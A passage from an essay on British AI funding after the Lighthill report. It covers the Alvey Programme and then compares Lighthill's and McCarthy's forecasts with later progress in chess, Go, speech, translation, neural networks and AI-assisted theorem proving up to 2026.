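Large-scale government support returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that proposed it. It paid for joint projects between companies and universities. Its £350 million budget covered microchips, software engineering and human-computer interfaces as well as AI, though the figure is sometimes quoted as if it were all for AI.

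Howe credits the revival in funding to expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to practical tasks such as diagnosing faults, because their success had weakened the effect of Lighthill's report. Lam mainly credits Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of computer, which made other governments afraid of falling behind. According to Howe, the Japanese plans were strongly influenced by the version of the programming language Prolog that David Warren had developed at Edinburgh while funding was scarce.

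Alvey's officials revived category B under a new name, "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", and Michie believed they were deliberately avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" because of Lighthill. The overview printed with a later edition of Lighthill's report traces this part of the programme to a meeting in September 1982. Michie thought the new label helped some subjects and hurt others. Researchers could justify work on planning and search as operations research (the mathematical study of how to organise complex activities), and logic programming needed no connection with AI. Machine learning was harder to fit in, and in his account private and commercial efforts had to rescue parts of it.

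Alvey nevertheless greatly increased the number of people in the field. Lam quotes the official reviewer's estimate that it added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research. At Edinburgh, the department grew from 4 academic staff to 15 and took up robotics again. Alvey also gave the university major funding over five years for a project on recognising continuous speech. Lighthill thought earlier researchers had wasted their money on that goal.

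Not everyone thought the new money was well spent. Lam complained that the reviewer had mostly counted staff and other means of doing research, when the point was to produce something useful. McCarthy complained of nearly the opposite, that governments planning for technological advantage tended to ignore science, and gave Alvey as an example. He was less sure about Japan's Fifth Generation project, but thought that some of its goals needed conceptual advances that couldn't be scheduled, however much money was spent.

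In 1982, as the programme was taking shape, Needham and the Cambridge mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer judged Lighthill's report "right for its day". This let them support new spending without calling the old cuts a mistake. Needham had endorsed the report in 1973, so he was not an independent judge.

Lighthill replied to their reassessment in a letter that year, in which he welcomed Alvey and blamed the earlier trouble on the attempt to link automation with neurobiology. His support was consistent with his report, because knowledge-based systems for industry belonged in category A and depended on the detailed human knowledge he had praised in DENDRAL.

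His explanation of what had gone wrong is less convincing. Michie quotes a 1986 interview in which Lighthill said much the same thing, describing his aim as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists. Michie replied that British AI had no neurobiologists when Lighthill wrote. It did have psychologists, including Gregory, and Michie thought Lighthill might have been loosely calling them neurobiologists. But Michie considered their work essential to FREDDY, which owed much to Gregory's ideas about perception and to Harry Barrow, who had trained as a psychologist. And Lighthill's main technical objection in 1972 had been the combinatorial explosion, which would limit a program whether or not biologists were involved.

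### What the cuts can prove

A decision to stop funding research shows what the funder believed about it, and perhaps that the funder wanted to spend the money on something else, but it is not evidence that the research was hopeless. Michie's department had listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for 1968 to 1973, and cancelling its main project did not change their quality. But the number of publications does not show that the work would have led to intelligent robots.

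Lighthill's forecast may have come true partly because people acted on it. Lam thought the worldwide scale of AI research ruled this out, since a British report could not have stopped work in America or Japan. Michie answered that this was no comfort to British researchers, whose careers and laboratories the report had damaged. He added that Britain had done a substantial share of the world's best AI work in 1973. But he had estimated at the time that the American effort was at least twenty times larger than the British one, which supports Lam's argument.

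Lam was mostly right about the world but wrong about Britain. Lighthill had predicted that category B would keep missing its larger aims and then lose its funding. In Britain it lost its funding first, partly because of his report, so slow British progress over the next decade does not independently confirm that he was right.

The size of the field makes slow progress even harder to interpret. Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noted in the same 1990 exchange that her university had about twenty-five times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. In *Re Lam*, she was more surprised that AI had made so much progress than depressed that it had made so little. Lam suggested in his rejoinder that molecular biology had attracted more people because it had delivered more. That may be true, but a field also needs people before it can deliver anything, and the British figures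 are not enough to separate the two effects.

Lam also said that we cannot test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill. He noted that the American AI industry was in trouble by 1990, with annual sales in the hundreds of millions of dollars when some forecasters had expected $4 billion. This is some evidence that AI could disappoint people without Lighthill's influence, although sales are a poor measure of basic research. American research is a fairer test of Lighthill's forecast than British research, because the SRC did not control American funding.

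## How each side's claims compare with later AI progress

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead from July 1972, so 1997 is the fair date for judging most of his forecasts. He thought anything after 2000 was too uncertain to guide decisions. Later progress can still show that his reasoning was wrong, but not that these forecasts failed. McCarthy's claims are harder to judge because he dated almost none of them, the main exception being a bet on chess that he lost.

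### Lighthill's forecasts

| Lighthill's view | By 1997 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No general system would learn over a large store of knowledge before 2000 | Right | Language models do this, but they came after his limit |
| Letters predicting human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and superhuman machines by 2000 were too optimistic | Right | Right, since neither arrived on time |
| Handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach" | Wrong | Wrong |
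| Speech recognition worked only for small vocabularies, and learning would help little | Wrong, but only just | Wrong |
| A versatile commercial translator was unlikely | Mostly right | Wrong |
| Learning was not applicable to chess "at present" | Right about the leading programs | Self-taught programs took the lead in 2017 |
| Automation succeeded only with detailed knowledge of the subject | Mostly right | Wrong as a general rule |
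| AI would split between engineering and brain science | Partly right | Wrong |
| The general-purpose robot was a mirage | Right | Wrong about software, less clear for machines with bodies |

Lighthill was most accurate about general intelligence. No machines like the ones his correspondents had described existed by 2000. He also thought the 1970s were the wrong decade to start building programs that could teach a whole subject in ordinary language, and none came into general use in that decade.

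Lighthill's pessimism was most mistaken about handwriting recognition. By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read millions of cheques a day. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had arrived at Edinburgh as a doctoral student in 1972. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about those years, he recalls that Steve Isard suggested he try handwritten characters because they were a simpler problem than language. Lighthill lists Isard among the people who had helped him, so he could probably have got a more hopeful opinion about handwriting.

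Software that could recognize ordinary speech went on sale in 1997, just before the 25 years ended. Dragon NaturallySpeaking could take continuous dictation on a personal computer. Lighthill had expected the combinatorial explosion to restrict learning to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. But English words share about 40 basic sounds, so a program that learns the sounds does not have to learn every word from scratch.

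Hinton also remembers that Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, was worried by an early result in speech recognition. A hidden Markov model, a fairly simple statistical model of sequences, had beaten an elaborate system of symbols and rules because it could learn from examples. Hinton's students improved on such models in 2009 by using neural networks to identify the sounds, and by 2012 Google had put the method into Android phones.

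Machine translation fitted Lighthill's expectations for longer. From 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and many stock phrases, and this was the kind of narrow success he expected. General-purpose translation programs had some paying users by 1997, but their output was rough. The big improvement came after 2014, from neural networks that read a whole sentence before producing its translation. Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever helped introduce them.

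The field did partly split. By the 1990s, researchers in vision, speech, language and robotics had their own conferences and largely their own methods. But these areas did not become part of control engineering and neurobiology, and after 2012 neural networks brought their methods back together. Hinton says that in the 1970s "AI" meant the symbolic approach, and that he later tried to stop people from calling neural networks AI. He failed, partly because funders and companies preferred the name "AI".

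### The Levy bet and Deep Blue

McCarthy's bet began at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh in August 1968. David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, had just beaten him in a friendly game. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 against it. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that Michie, who was sitting nearby, agreed to take half.

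The terms of the chess bet with Levy were harder than McCarthy's review suggested. McCarthy wrote that he would lose £250 if programs were still no better than experienced amateurs by 1978, but the bet required a program to win a match against Levy, who became an International Master in 1969. Lighthill also listed Levy among his helpers.

Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in August and September 1978 against Chess 4.7, which ran on a supercomputer. He won 3½–1½, with a draw, two wins, a loss and a final win, according to the game records in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*. Two more American researchers had joined the bet by then. In a letter printed in the wiki's *David Levy*, Levy reported that McCarthy, Michie and Seymour Papert of MIT had paid promptly, but the fourth man had not.

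McCarthy lost his chess bet with International Master David Levy, but he was right that programs would improve. A program that could win a game against Levy was clearly stronger than the county club players to whom Lighthill's report had compared chess programs. Another program, Deep Thought, beat Levy 4–0 in 1989, eleven years after McCarthy's deadline.

Other experts made the opposite mistake and underestimated chess computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. After Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to win. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, two months before Lighthill's 25-year period ended. McDermott admitted his mistake within days in *How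 Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

Deep Blue's method counted against McCarthy's 1974 prediction that master-level chess would probably require programs to recognise general patterns, such as how a rook and an advanced pawn can work together. Deep Blue instead combined the machine's speed, about 200 million positions a second, with chess knowledge that came largely from people. Lighthill had described the programs of 1972 in similar terms.

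McCarthy largely accepted this in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in which he accused chess programmers of substituting computing power for thought. He explained that around 1969 programs stopped selecting promising moves and began to examine every move. They played better because the old selection methods sometimes threw out good moves.

This weakens McCarthy's best example from 1974, the discovery that chess programs usually lost by missing important lines. The solution that worked was to check every move rather than choose more cleverly. (He later added a note that Deep Blue did some selection deep in the search.)

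McCarthy still thought programs could reach champion level with far less computing power, and he proposed tournaments that strictly limited how much they could use. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. They would have produced very fast flies but only a little science.

In 2017, AlphaZero, a program from the Google company DeepMind, provided evidence for McCarthy's side. It learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules, and then beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. It had learned to judge positions for itself, so Lighthill's claim that the intelligence in chess programs came from people no longer held. However, its training used thousands of specialised chips, and the patterns it learned are numbers in a network rather than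 the explicit chess ideas McCarthy wanted. Kasparov thinks AlphaZero has kept chess useful for studying thought, even though a phone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

### Go, driving and general schemes

McCarthy was more definite about the board game Go. In 1974 he wrote that a successful program would certainly have to divide a position into parts, analyse them separately and combine the results. He repeated this in 1997. A Go position can offer up to 361 moves, against about 40 in chess, so he thought no program could examine them all. To show why dividing a position matters, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, which people would play almost as well as ordinary chess but programs could not search deeply.

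DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in 2016. McCarthy was right that the program would have to concentrate on a few promising moves, but wrong that programmers would have to make it divide up the board. Its networks may have learned to do something similar, so he could still be right that good play involves it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes AlphaGo as the first rumbling of the changes that followed.

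McCarthy said that driving would definitely need AI, and he was right. In 2020, the American company Waymo began carrying members of the public in driverless cars, which use neural networks to recognise their surroundings. The cars also depend on detailed maps and keep to approved areas, so they avoid some of the difficulty of the uncontrolled environment McCarthy had in mind.

Later progress in AI has given fairly good support to McCarthy's hope that a general scheme for intelligence would eventually prove adequate. The closest candidate is the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that can process text, images, computer code and mathematical proofs. But McCarthy was thinking of schemes such as PLANNER, in which people stated what they knew, whereas a transformer acquires most of its knowledge from examples.

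### Neural networks

Neural networks later succeeded, which neither man expected. McCarthy believed that studying individual neurons would reveal little about thought. Minsky had shown in 1954 that networks of almost any proposed model neuron could compute anything, so the details of the neuron did not determine which higher-level processes were possible. This was a reasonable argument about what networks could compute, but much of their later value came from their ability to learn.

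McCarthy also doubted that groups of neurons would learn much without some additional organisation, and this doubt has held up better. Modern networks arrange their units in layers and usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

McCarthy was wrong to dismiss statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, sorted photographs into classes, the approach to perception he had complained about. Language models also learn from a statistical task, predicting the next piece of text. McCarthy was right that a program that sees should be able to describe a scene, but statistical learning turned out to be a good way to build such a program.

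Hinton credits Lighthill with being sympathetic to neural networks and 30 or 50 years ahead of his time in seeing that symbolic AI was the wrong approach. Lighthill had put neural networks in category C, which he supported.

This gives Lighthill too much credit. He supported neural networks only as models of the brain, and did not suggest that they would read cheques or translate languages. He warned that software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself. Hinton also spent his career competing with symbolic AI, so he has a reason to like a report that attacked it.

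Neural networks had little support as a route to AI when Hinton was doing his doctorate. His supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, had worked on them but gave them up at about the time Hinton arrived, partly because of Winograd's thesis. Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if his networks did not work within six months, and then asking for six more. In 1973 he gave a talk, which he thinks nobody understood, about a network that could interrupt one task to do a smaller one and then return to the first.

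### How learning helps with the combinatorial explosion

Hinton also thinks that Lighthill was completely right about the combinatorial explosion, and McCarthy completely wrong, assuming computers would not become a million times faster. He believes both men made that assumption. Hinton is unfair to McCarthy, who wrote in his review that AI researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning.

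Speed alone also helps search less than one might expect. With 35 moves available at each turn, a computer a million times faster can search just under 4 moves deeper in the same time, or just under 8 with the best possible pruning. The extra depth was very useful in chess, where a program only has to see far enough ahead to beat its opponent. In most other problems, faster computers helped more by making it possible to train large neural networks than by searching deeper.

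A trained network can reduce the number of choices a program considers. Suppose it picks the 3 most promising of 35 chess moves at each turn. Looking 8 moves ahead then means examining 6,561 lines (3⁸) instead of 2.25 trillion (35⁸). Looking 16 moves ahead means examining about 43 million. The number of lines still grows exponentially, but by a factor of 3 per move instead of 35. But the network may discard the best move, which alpha-beta pruning never does.

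Learning can also help to split a problem into parts. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step has 10 options, a blind search has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences to check. If a program can guess ten intermediate results, each 10 steps from the last, it has ten searches of 10¹⁰ sequences, or 10¹¹ sequences in total. McCarthy had said that any problem solver needs to be able to split problems in this way. Guessing the right intermediate results is hard, but a model that has learned from a lot of mathematics can make better guesses.

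Hinton gives a related reason. He says many combinatorial explosions happen only when a system represents each combination separately. Twenty features that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, but a network can represent all of them with 20 units, one for each feature. What the network learns about one feature can then help with every combination that includes it.

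Theorem proving is a good test, because Lighthill reported that the combinatorial explosion had defeated hopes for it and McCarthy admitted that some people had been too optimistic. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which tasks are hard for computers. Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof, has confirmed it.

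In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean version is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If a blind search had only two options for each line, the number of possible texts would have more than 5 million digits. No computer could try that many texts, so the models must have been extremely good at choosing what to try.

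But the combinatorial explosion remains, and some of the new theorems are about how hard certain problems are. The Unique Games proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Computer scientists know of no efficient method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most believe that none exists.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved another result, about the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n table of numbers. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the additions and multiplications needed as roughly n raised to a power that grows in proportion to the cube root of log n. The number of operations therefore eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, whatever the method. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

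Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion is a general obstacle, but wrong to expect it to keep stopping programs from solving the problems people most wanted to solve. A problem can be very hard in its worst cases and still have many cases that a well-trained program can solve. Programs still fail on some problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes an August 2026 comment by Noam Brown of OpenAI that the company's model had tried other major problems without success.

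The new proofs would not have satisfied McCarthy completely. He had complained about researchers who got a computer to do something new but could not explain how. Lean can show that a proof is correct without helping anyone understand why, and according to Aaronson, people had understood almost none of the proofs when OpenAI released its results.

### General-purpose programs and robots in 2026

Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage, and he counted SHRDLU and chess programs as robots, so his claim covered software. That broad claim held through the twentieth century but no longer does. OpenAI describes a single model, GPT-6 Astra, that can fill in forms, research a subject online, analyse scientific data, build a website and test software. It scored 72.6% on a test of how well models operate a computer. Such models still depend on what people have written, but nobody has to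 prepare the knowledge for each subject by hand, as DENDRAL's makers did.

These programs are still worse than skilled people at some tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This limit is important, but Lighthill had doubted that a program could solve problems over a wide field at all, and these models clearly can.

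The same results do not count against McCarthy, because he set no date for machines to match people. He wrote in his *Outline of Debate Presentation* only that it might take a long time.

Lighthill's thesis has held up longer for physical robots. In 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have people guide it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. NEO is a long way from a robot that can do any household job by itself, and Lighthill was right that hands and eyes would be much harder than they looked. Robotics is changing quickly, so this example may understate what the best robots could do by the end of 2026.
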